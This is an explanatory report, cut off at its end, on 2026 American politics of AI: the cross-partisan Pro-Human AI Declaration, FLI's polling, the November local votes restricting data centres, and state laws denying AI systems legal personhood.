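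The participants wrote the declaration in several workshops and finalised it after a meeting in New Orleans, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). About 90 people attended that meeting in January, and they did not know who the other guests were until they walked into the room, according to a reporter's account reproduced in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). The guest list on the meeting's web page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the union federation AFL-CIO and *War Room*, the programme of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. It also includes a mother whose 15-year-old son died because of a "choking challenge" that spread on social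 media. Attendees did not have to sign the declaration.

FLI deliberately left out the AI industry. Technology executives had attended its 2017 Asilomar conference, and Emilia Javorsky of FLI said that corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. Few Americans trust AI companies, so the industry's absence probably made the text more credible, but it also meant that the companies that would have to follow the rules had not agreed to them.

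A little over 100 individuals had signed the declaration at its launch. By 23 November 2026, the list had 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The individuals include Bannon; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; and Mustafa Suleyman, who had announced a Microsoft team to build "humanist superintelligence" four months before the declaration. The organisations range from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to a travel website and a river club, and some are listed more than once, so the range of signatories is more impressive than their number.

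Signatories commit to little, because they agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. This may explain how Suleyman could sign a text that would prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions were met.

### What the principles offer frightened people

The preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. This covers all the ways people fear losing relevance, as workers, citizens, and friends or carers. But FLI wrote the preamble itself, and none of the 33 principles forbids a company from replacing a worker. A firm could use a machine to take all the translator's clients and still comply, as long as it labelled the translations, accepted liability for mistakes and did not become a monopoly.

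The principle that comes closest to helping her would require "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life. It rules out "unilateral corporate or government decree". She would have a say in the transition, but she might not get her old job back. But gradual disempowerment may never come up for a decision. Ten thousand firms can each buy translation software without anyone deciding to abolish translators, and a legislature would have to notice the trend before it could vote on it.

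The signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition is unusual, because regulators normally approve a safe and effective medicine whether or not the public likes the idea of it. Under the declaration, even if scientists agreed that a superintelligent system was perfectly safe, people could refuse it because they did not want to live in a world where nobody needed them.

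Another principle would forbid AI development that severely limits humanity's future options or irreversibly limits people's control over their future. This addresses value lock-in and protects people not yet born, who cannot vote or be polled. It could also trouble some of the religious signatories, because a congregation that uses an AI tutor to make sure its children never doubt may hope for something close to lock-in on a small scale.

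The declaration deals most directly with family and faith. It states that AI should not "supplant the foundational relationships that give life meaning", which include faith communities, and that it must not curtail religious practice. If the translator's children took all their questions about God to a chatbot instead of to her, she could point to this principle. The declaration protects her place in her children's lives better than the values she hopes to pass on, because it contains less about what the chatbot may tell them. AI systems that do the work of doctors, lawyers, financial advisers or therapists would owe their users the same loyalty as a human professional, but teachers are not among the examples.

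### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society could remain stable when its citizens held incompatible religions and philosophies. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rules of justice for different and even conflicting reasons. A Catholic might defend freedom of conscience because God wants people to believe freely, while an atheist might defend it because nobody has the authority to tell others what to believe.

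Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion, so any tolerance between them existed only because neither could win. Such a peace ends when one side becomes strong enough to break it. An overlapping consensus survives changes in power because each side believes the rules are right.

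In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people can often agree on a particular decision without agreeing on a theory behind it, or even having one. Two judges can both find that a factory owner should pay for poisoning a river, even if one wants to protect property and the other wants to protect fish. Sunstein also described the opposite case, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone supports free speech, for instance, but people disagree about whether it protects pornography.

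The declaration contains both specific and vague demands. A conservative and a socialist who agree that companies must label AI-generated videos have agreed on something definite, but they may have agreed on very little if they both say that prosperity should be "shared broadly".

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published its own statement alongside the declaration. The institute supports the spirit of the principles but adds that work is "an essential element of human dignity" and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. It wants workers to help decide when and how companies deploy AI, so that the technology does not displace them. Its eight policies include stronger collective bargaining and a voice for workers in AI research and development. The declaration's 33 principles do not include this protection for jobs, and the other signatories did not endorse the institute's statement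 by signing the declaration.

Others signed for reasons the unions might not share. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families", Hardin reports. The campaign group Ekō asked the public to sign, saying billionaires were racing to conquer AI and treating the world as a laboratory (Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026)). The Project Liberty Institute signed but said the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration".

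This agreement is closer to what Sunstein described than to Rawls's consensus. Rawls meant principles for the basic institutions of a society, which citizens would keep supporting even when that required sacrifice. Agreeing with the spirit of a text has not yet required much sacrifice from the signatories. Such an agreement can still be useful. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began as one, and lawyers and campaigners have relied on it ever since.

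### Where the agreement could break

The preamble promises technology "in support of human flourishing" without saying who decides what that is. One principle would stop AI companies from depriving children of "essential experiences for healthy development". Suppose a 14-year-old from a religious family asks an AI tutor whether it is wrong to be gay. A teachers' union might consider a sympathetic answer essential to the child's health, while an evangelical signatory might see the same answer as an attack on the child's family and faith. The declaration's wording supports both views.

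Sharing the benefits would cause a different dispute, because the signatories have not chosen a method. Unions could bargain for higher wages for their members, but that would not help a self-employed translator. A public income would reach her, but she would then depend on a government that may no longer need her. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would make her less dependent, but current investors would have to give up some of their shares or accept dilution. The declaration also leaves open whether Americans must share the benefits with people abroad.

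"Strong public buy-in" could mean a majority in opinion polls, a vote in Congress or a referendum. If 55% of Americans approved of superintelligence in a poll, a company might claim that it had permission, and the 45% who objected could no longer block it. If approval required two-thirds in every large country, a few governments could block superintelligence for decades. A company could also try to create buy-in by advertising, or by giving people a chatbot that argued for superintelligence. The signatories probably wouldn't discover how much they disagreed until someone claimed that the condition had been met.

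### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to build on the declaration. FLI puts attendance at more than 650, whereas WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports nearly 300 people in the ballroom where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke. The speakers came from both parties. Actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also took part. The assembly mainly let these people appear together. News reports describe speeches, but no vote or new policy agreement.

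Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other and wanted very different things. Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, and announced a bill with the Democratic congressman Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bannon said Congress would be too slow and demanded that the president act. Bannon also wanted to stop China from getting American chips and to send all Chinese nationals in American AI laboratories back to China.

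Both proposals fit badly with the declaration. A permanent ban would leave the public no chance to consent later. Action by the president alone looks like the "unilateral" decree that the signatories rejected, although Bannon could reply that voters elected the president. The proposals would also undermine each other, since China has little reason to sign a treaty with a country that is expelling its citizens. A common rival had brought Bannon onto a stage with Sanders without making him friendlier towards foreigners, and his demand recalls the experiment in which people who read about automation chose to lay off more immigrants.

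There was more agreement about the danger itself. Casar wanted to ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control". Chip Roy, a Republican from the neighbouring district in Texas, feared unemployment and spoke of the dignity of work and humans' God-given dominion over the planet (The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026)). Each had his own reasons to oppose what the companies were doing. It is easier to oppose a plan together than to design its replacement, because people can object to the same plan while wanting incompatible alternatives.

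The same day, more than 50 organisations announced a more permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). FLI's Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, design its own AI systems and cooperate with countries other than the United States and China. To do this, its members will have to decide what words such as "fair" and "safe" mean, which the declaration's signatories could leave open.

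### What the poll found

FLI also polled 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, about two weeks before the launch. In the main question, voters chose between two visions of AI, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, progress moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

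The first vision won by 80% to 10%, with 10% unsure. Among 2024 voters, 89% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 73% of Trump's chose it. The declaration's website presents this as a choice of "human control over speed by 8 to 1", but human control was only one of about half a dozen protections in the first vision. Someone who cared only about protecting children from chatbots, and had no view on monopolies or superintelligence, would have picked it too.

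FLI also asked about several of these protections in separate pairs of statements.

| Preferred option | Support | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole first vision | 80% | Fast development with light rules | 10% |
| Humans decide what to delegate and can stop AI systems | 77% | More independence for AI, for speed and scale | 11% |
| AI does not replace relationships, and children get extra protection | 73% | AI may act as tutor, coach or companion if users want | 15% |
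| Companies are responsible for harm | 72% | Penalties only for real negligence and fraud | 15% |
| No monopolies, and broadly shared benefits | 69% | Concentration is natural, with no forced sharing | 16% |

The whole vision was more popular than any of these parts. Since 80% chose the whole and only 69% chose the option on monopolies and sharing, at least 11% of voters must have chosen the package without choosing that part. The share who wanted all four parts cannot be higher than 69%. In theory it could be zero, because the shares who did not choose each part (23%, 27%, 28% and 31%) add up to more than 100%. But it is probably well above zero, since people who favour one protection usually favour others.

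The second vision also combined several positions, so a voter who wanted both fast progress and strict liability had to give up one of them or answer that she was not sure. In FLI's summary, neither vision mentioned trade-offs. Voters did not have to say whether they would still want firm human control if it meant waiting longer for a cancer drug or falling behind China.

The question on superintelligence had a similar problem. About 69% agreed that it should be prohibited until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it, while 9% disagreed. Someone who trusted scientists but saw no need to consult the public would probably have agreed too, so we can't tell from this result how many Americans want the public veto that makes this principle unusual.

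FLI had an interest in the outcome, since it was about to campaign for these principles and was spending up to $8 million on advertisements. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 435 people. These problems are not enough to overturn an eight-to-one result, and other pollsters have found similar attitudes. The poll is good evidence that most Americans want limits on AI, but we can't infer much from it about which limits they would accept once they knew the drawbacks.

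### People who want something else

The 15% who would let AI act as a tutor, coach or companion would be about 23 million people among the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024. A housebound widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may have no friendships left for it to replace. The declaration would not take the chatbot away from him outright, but it would forbid designs that cause compulsive use through "attachment formation", and a good companion is one that people become attached to. Signatories could answer that they object to manipulation, and that he remains free to choose a system that doesn't exploit his loneliness. That answer works only if regulators can distinguish systems that exploit loneliness from those that don't.

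The preamble is less favorable to people who hope to enhance their bodies or minds. It refers to an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which groups people who want implants to improve their memory with people who would welcome human extinction. However, none of the 33 principles bans enhancement, and one protects individual liberty. A supporter of enhancement could sign the principles and reject the preamble, but she would join a coalition in which people like Toscano see her hopes as the enemy.

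A prohibition on superintelligence could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million preventable deaths. In a world of a little over 8 billion people, a one-year delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. A 20-year delay would have to lower it by about 5 points. This calculation includes only people alive today and assumes that superintelligence would be very capable and beneficial. On these assumptions, a short delay seems easy to justify if the danger is real, but a veto with no time limit seems much harder to defend.

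The poor have particular reason to object to waiting for superintelligence, because a patient in rural Malawi may have no doctor at all, while one in Boston has good hospitals nearby. Trust in AI brands is higher in Africa, Asia and South America than in rich English-speaking countries, yet FLI polled only Americans. If "public buy-in" means the approval of the American public, people who are already comfortable would decide how long everyone else waits.

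Richardson reports in *Keep the Future Human* that Aguirre offered a partial reply in New Orleans, arguing that AI could speed up drug development and cancer treatment as a tool under human control, without superintelligence. Participants pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If such tools can deliver most of the medical benefit, the prohibition would harm the sick much less, but nobody yet knows what share they can deliver. Aguirre also warned that superintelligence would absorb power rather than distribute it. If he is right, the patient in Malawi has no assurance that a cure would reach her, although cheap drugs have often reached people with no power.

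Other opponents want AI to advance faster. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of a "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, used the China argument against a moratorium just before the assembly, WKAR reported. Sanders's proposed treaty would meet his objection if China signed it and inspectors could verify compliance. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute questioned the motives of those calling for rules, noting that AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and gained a monopoly that lasted decades. His suspicion applies more to AI companies that ask for regulation than to a coalition that excluded them from its meeting and wrote a principle against their influence.

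## The American votes on data centres in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states answered ballot questions about data centres, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI systems. Unlike the signatories of the declaration, who could only ask for limits on AI, these voters could impose some, and they did so almost everywhere. But the questions dealt with electricity, land and permits, so the results do not directly show how many voters feared being replaced by AI.

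### What passed

Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centres in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. Voters favoured limits in 40 of the measures.

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some, usually the largest | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
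| Apply zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Require voters' approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezone or open land for data centres | 5 | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
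| Add a review of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

The journalist Brian Merchant also gives a total of 41, and in *A generative election* (2026) he quotes a Semafor report that residents of more than 30 localities in nine states voted for limits. The two figures are compatible because the nine states exclude North Dakota, where the one exception occurred, and some places held several votes. Wilmington, Ohio, held four, one for each piece of land that a developer wanted rezoned, so the 40 measures came from at most 37 places.

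Other counts are slightly higher. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 measures, using a tracker built by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a count of 47. The trackers probably differ in which questions they count as being about data centres. For example, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes voter-approval rules only if they were written to stop a data centre. The differences barely affect the result. Even Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people, did not clearly vote in favour of data centres. Its voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before officials approved large industrial projects.

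Across the country, 77% of those who voted on these measures sided against data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). These voters were not representative of Americans, because citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, which usually happens only where many residents are already angry. In several Ohio towns, bans won between 76% and 82% of the vote, while an October poll found that 55% of adults statewide opposed data centres in their communities (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

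National opinion turned quickly against data centres. In September 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found Americans evenly split, with 44% in favour of data centres (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). By August 2026, Heatmap found that 75% opposed having one in their community (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to a local AI data centre in March. In an Annenberg poll, opposition rose from 49% to 61% during the year (PBS, *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*).

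### Edgewater and Trenton

Edgewater, on Florida's Atlantic coast, banned data centres before any company had proposed one there or anywhere else in the county, according to WFTV's *Edgewater residents to vote on potential AI data center bans this November* (2026). The mayor, Diezel DePew, admitted that the city did not have enough data, but said it knew that data centres used a lot of water and power. Residents already had reasons to distrust developers' plans. Flooding had led the city to stop all building in 2025, and a development of more than 70,000 acres, partly zoned for industry, was under way in Edgewater and a neighbouring city.

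The council unanimously passed an immediate ban in September so that no company could apply before the election. DePew said in FOX 35 Orlando's *Edgewater approves ban on AI data centers as Orange County weighs moratorium* (2026) that the city still needed a vote because five council members could repeal an ordinance, but only the voters could remove a ban from the city charter, which works like a local constitution. Residents overwhelmingly approved Charter Amendment 4, which put the ban in the charter.

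Trenton, a city of about 13,000 people in south-west Ohio, already faced two data centre projects when its residents voted. Amazon planned a 1,000-megawatt data centre on land the city hoped to annex, and the property company Prologis was building one of 250 megawatts. A group of neighbours collected signatures for Issue 17, a charter amendment that limits new data centres to 25 megawatts, about the average demand of 20,000 American homes. The amendment passed with 80% of the vote, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026).

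The opposing campaign, with money from Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, bought advertisements and sent people door to door. The city said the data centres would pay for a year without its general fund property tax, millions of dollars for schools and a 30% discount on YMCA membership. Residents turned the offer down. A larger payment might have persuaded them, since one year's tax relief is a small return for living beside a huge industrial site for decades.

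Issue 17 may not stop the project already under way, and Prologis says the result does not affect it. The legal question is whether the company has vested rights, which can let a developer finish under the old rules. A lawyer for the campaign thinks Prologis may not have them, because it has done only site work, and he says Ohio's courts have not settled when a project this large gains such rights (WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

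### Were people voting against replacement?

Most opponents give local reasons. In Quinnipiac's poll, they mainly cited electricity costs, water and noise. Two mothers in Hilliard, Ohio, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about an Amazon site beside their children's playground. One missed seeing deer among the trees, and the other could now hear the highway from her house. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI in general.

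The measures fit these reasons. A 25-megawatt cap restricts data centres by size, so it allows a small one that runs chatbots and forbids a large one that stores family photographs. The ban in Piqua, Ohio, covers any building above that size used mainly for "digital information services", according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

A competing explanation is that people have a general fear of AI and direct it at the nearest thing they can vote on. A translator, for example, cannot vote on whether her clients use AI or who trains her children's AI tutor, but she can vote against a data centre proposed for her town. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls land-use disputes a proxy for anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. In WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, an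 interviewee called data centres the most tangible form of the threat people see in AI, including the threat to their jobs.

The reasons people give cannot rule this out. A planning board can generally act on a complaint about noise but not on a complaint that AI will make translators obsolete, so campaigners have reason to talk about noise even if they are worried about AI. People may also not know why they dislike a building.

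The best evidence for a wider fear comes from exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. But self-interest could produce the same pattern, because someone who expects nothing good from AI has no reason to accept even a small rise in her electricity bill for it.

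Better tests would vary one thing at a time.

| Test | If local costs explain the votes | If a wider fear explains them |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the same building as an AI centre or a film-streaming centre | Equal opposition | More opposition to AI |
| Guarantee that the developer pays for all power, water and noise problems | Opposition largely disappears | Much of it remains |
| Propose the building in a distant state with a separate grid | Few people care | Many still object |
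| Compare people with similar bills but different risks of losing work to AI | Equal opposition | More opposition from those at risk |

Only the last test is specific to the fear of losing work. The others would also detect people who dislike AI because of surveillance, fake videos or the billionaires who own it.

The November votes are rough versions of these tests. Edgewater's ban, with no data centre project planned there, looks like a sign of wider fear, but the city floods and so has reason to plan ahead. Campaigners in Ohio hope to put a 25-megawatt cap on the 2027 ballot, and because it would apply statewide, it would do much more than protect their own neighbourhoods. But electricity users share a grid, so a data centre 100 miles away can still raise their bills.

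The timing suggests that general fear of AI did not cause the change by itself. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI has barely moved since 2023, whereas opposition to data centres rose sharply within a year. The biggest changes were probably in the number of projects, the price of electricity and the attention politicians gave to both. If an older fear of AI played a part, it seems most likely to have made people quicker to object once a project came near. Merchant (2026), in *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections. Ft. Paris Marx*, makes the related argument that the backlash belongs with everything else Americans are angry about.

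Concern about relevance shows more clearly in complaints about how officials made decisions. Piqua's commissioners approved a data centre for Meta by an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. Paul Simmons, a commissioner who had voted against the project, said residents who came to speak "had been ignored, made fun of, treated horribly". A year later, voters banned large data centres and removed three commissioners. These residents wanted their consent as citizens to count, whether or not they worried about their jobs.

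### What earlier automation did to votes

Automation has changed votes before, but usually without turning voters against machines. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each person's exposure to automation by estimating which jobs someone with that background would have held before robots spread, how easy those jobs were to automate, and how fast the country was adopting robots. Current jobs alone would have been misleading, because a factory worker who moved to a shop after losing work to a robot would have seemed safe from robots. In their 2021 paper, they reported that people with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for traditional cultural views and hostility to immigrants.

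Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found something similar in the United States, where support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in local labour markets with more robots, even after they adjusted for trade and other influences. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. This assumes that nothing else would have changed, so it is better evidence that robots affected votes than that they decided the presidency.

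Telling people about automation has much weaker effects. The three experiments in Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* convinced American workers that automation threatened jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The European and American voters had lived through years of economic change, whereas Zhang's participants had only read about it. If this explains the difference, forecasts of job losses may do little to change which policies people want until the losses happen.

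These studies make the displacement explanation more plausible but don't confirm it for 2026. The use of robots raised support for parties that campaigned mainly on immigration, so people can direct economic fear at something other than its cause. But most people in Trenton had probably not lost work to AI, and data centres are much more closely connected to AI than immigrants are to robots.

Fear of being replaced by AI may also make people less willing to take part in politics. In a 2026 paper, Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed answers from about 37,000 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI would replace jobs rather than create them were less satisfied with democracy. In experiments in Britain and the United States, presenting AI as a replacement for workers reduced people's trust in democracy and their willingness to take part in political decisions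 about the technology.

The campaigners in Ohio, by contrast, spent months collecting signatures. In Upper Sandusky, they were 20 signatures short two days after handing in their petition and went out again for more, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. They had a specific target and a realistic chance of winning. Few people who worry about AI in general have either, which may be why resignation is common among them. A local victory might restore some of the sense of control that the Chinese participants lost when faced with the threat of robots, but nobody has tested that.

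### How much voters cared

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 23% who called them crucial. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the tech industry lobby group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that AI and data centres scored lowest of the five issues in that question. Merchant replied that nearly one in four was still very high.

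CBS's results support Kovacevich on the ranking. More than half of voters called data centres a major factor, but about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. Asked to choose the most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that a Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

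Voters can rank data centres low among their concerns and still produce landslides on ballot measures about them. A person choosing a senator has to weigh data centres against the price of food and every other issue, but Issue 17 was only about data centres. Voters may also count the same worry twice, since someone who fears her electricity bill can call both data centres and the cost of living a major factor. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted for Republican candidates, many of whom supported building more data centres.

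### What the industry's money bought

Technology executives spent heavily on the election. Marc Andreessen, an investor, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI set up Leading the Future, a fund for candidates friendly to AI. Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, which Mother Jones calls the most any individual has ever given in one election cycle. On the local measures, the campaign group Data Center Resistance estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent citizens by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in that figure, but Trenton shows that the spending was real.

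The money had little visible success. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted, a major beneficiary of Leading the Future, lost 50% to 45% to the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers". In a Los Angeles district, a left-wing challenger beat a Democratic congressman after attacking him for taking the fund's money. Musk spent $212 million to elect the Republican Ken Paxton to the Senate in Texas, according to Merchant, but Paxton trailed by 12 points in early counts.

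These defeats are weaker evidence about attitudes to AI than they seem. Only 38% of voters approved of Trump, and Democrats gained at least 262 state legislative seats, so many of the candidates would have struggled whoever paid for their advertisements. Musk also had reasons besides AI for donating. The results still suggest that money from the AI industry can become a liability, because opponents made it an issue in their own campaigns.

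Kleinman (2026), in *The pro-human movement is winning*, presented the results as a victory for the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration and listed "replacement for workers" among the things voters had had enough of. He works for the institute that organised the declaration. Voters may well feel that way, but no local measure included a question about replacing workers.

### What a vote on a building can achieve

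Local votes produced policy faster than Congress could have. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five measures for the whole year, but by the end of November voters had decided 47. The votes also gave people a right to refuse data centres, and that right does not depend on being useful to an employer. A plan against gradual disempowerment would have to provide such a right. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, developers now need voters' approval for any project above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

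But AI does not have to be near the people it replaces. Even if Trenton keeps out every data centre, a client there can still send the translator's work to a machine in another state or abroad. *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (Tom's Hardware) reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. Many of the bans, like Edgewater's, were in places with no developments to delay, and they may matter more later. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (The National Law Review, 2026), which gives a law firm's advice, suggests that owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because bans protect them from new competitors.

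The bans would do even less to protect values, because they don't address what chatbots teach children or who decides it. Someone whose main fear is for her faith could win every local vote without changing what an AI tutor teaches her children.

A town that can refuse a data centre could also ask for more than cheap gym membership, such as a permanent share of the revenue. But its power to refuse has limits. In Urbana, an Ohio city of about 11,000 people, 77% of voters backed a ban on data centres above 7.5 megawatts. The developer Thor Equities had already sued over earlier restrictions and offered the city $50 million to settle. If Urbana keeps fighting the lawsuit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million, or about $9,000 per resident.

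A lack of money can also weaken a ban. On 3 November, Florida's voters approved a larger property tax exemption for homeowners, which will reduce local governments' revenue. Four weeks later, commissioners in Orange County approved a 12-month pause on large data centres while they write rules. A clause lets them waive the pause, according to Central Florida Public Media's *How an Orange County commissioner ended up voting against her own data* (2026). Kelly Martinez Semrad, who had proposed the pause, wanted to remove the clause because she expected counties short of cash to look for quick ways to raise money, but the commissioners passed the version their staff had recommended.

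## Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood

Legislators in at least ten American states have considered whether the law could ever treat an AI system as a person, able to own property or run a company. Four states have passed laws on the question since 2022, all of which deny AI systems legal personhood.

### What makes something a legal person

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. If an agency refuses to pay a translator, she can sue the agency itself, although it has no body or feelings. She can usually collect only from the agency's assets, not its shareholders'. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, note that the idea is traditionally traced to Pope Innocent IV. In about 1250 he wrote that monasteries could hold certain rights, but of a different kind from a human being's, because a monastery has no soul.

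Legal personhood is separate from moral status. Something has moral status if its own interests count, as a dog's do because it can suffer. American law treats dogs as property and companies as persons, although nobody thinks a company feels pain. A legislature can therefore grant or deny AI systems personhood without deciding whether they feel anything.

Personhood also comes in degrees. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* distinguishes a "thin" kind, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from the "thick" kind that human citizens have, which adds political rights such as voting and free speech. The US Supreme Court has already extended one of these political rights to companies, ruling that they have a right to free speech and, in 2010, letting them spend without limit on independent political advertising.

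### The laws and bills

| State | Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 647 (2022) | Bars personhood for AI, animals, nature and objects | In force |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 (2023) | Defines "person" | In force |
| Utah | HB 249 (2024) | Bars courts and other public bodies from recognising AI as a person | In force; a lawsuit was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 (2026) | Leaves AI and machines out of "person" | Became law in April 2026 |
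| Oklahoma | HB 3546 (2026) | Would bar personhood for AI | Passed the House 94–2, stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | HB 469 (2025) | Would bar personhood, marriage, property and company office | No committee hearing between November 2025 and June 2026 |
| Missouri | HB 1746 and a Senate bill (2026) | Close to Ohio's | Committee hearings in early 2026 |
| Washington, South Carolina | Bills with Utah's list | Would bar personhood for AI and ten other categories | Not law by June 2026 |
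| Kentucky | Bill announced in September 2026 | Would say that AI is neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability | Not yet law |

AI was a side issue in the first two laws. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, mainly wanted to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for animals and nature, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that she warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law, *Personhood Status* (Idaho Code, 2023), exempts companies and towns that the state already recognised as legal persons.

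Utah's law has the firmest wording. Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, weather, land, plants and seven other categories. The bill passed the Senate 19–6 along party lines, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, then sued, calling the law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

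Liebman found that North Dakota's lawmakers had replaced their original ban with a weaker provision, a definition of "person" for interpreting the state's other statutes. The National Conference of State Legislatures summarises that definition as excluding AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still lists the law alongside Idaho's and Utah's.

Tennessee's lawmakers passed the same kind of law. One sponsor, Senator Mark Pody, wanted to draw a line between machines and "God-created life", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The first version also defined life and natural persons. On 6 April the Senate narrowed the bill to define only the word "person" (LegiList), and the House approved it 93–2 two days later (FastDemocracy).

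Republicans sponsored most of these measures, but a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, sponsored Kentucky's (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

### The reasons and the clauses they need

Sponsors say they mainly want to keep companies liable, stop machines from holding property or office, and protect the special place of human beings. The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* has separate clauses for each of these aims.

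| Reason | Clauses in Ohio's bill that serve it | Does it need a ban on personhood? |
|---|---|---|
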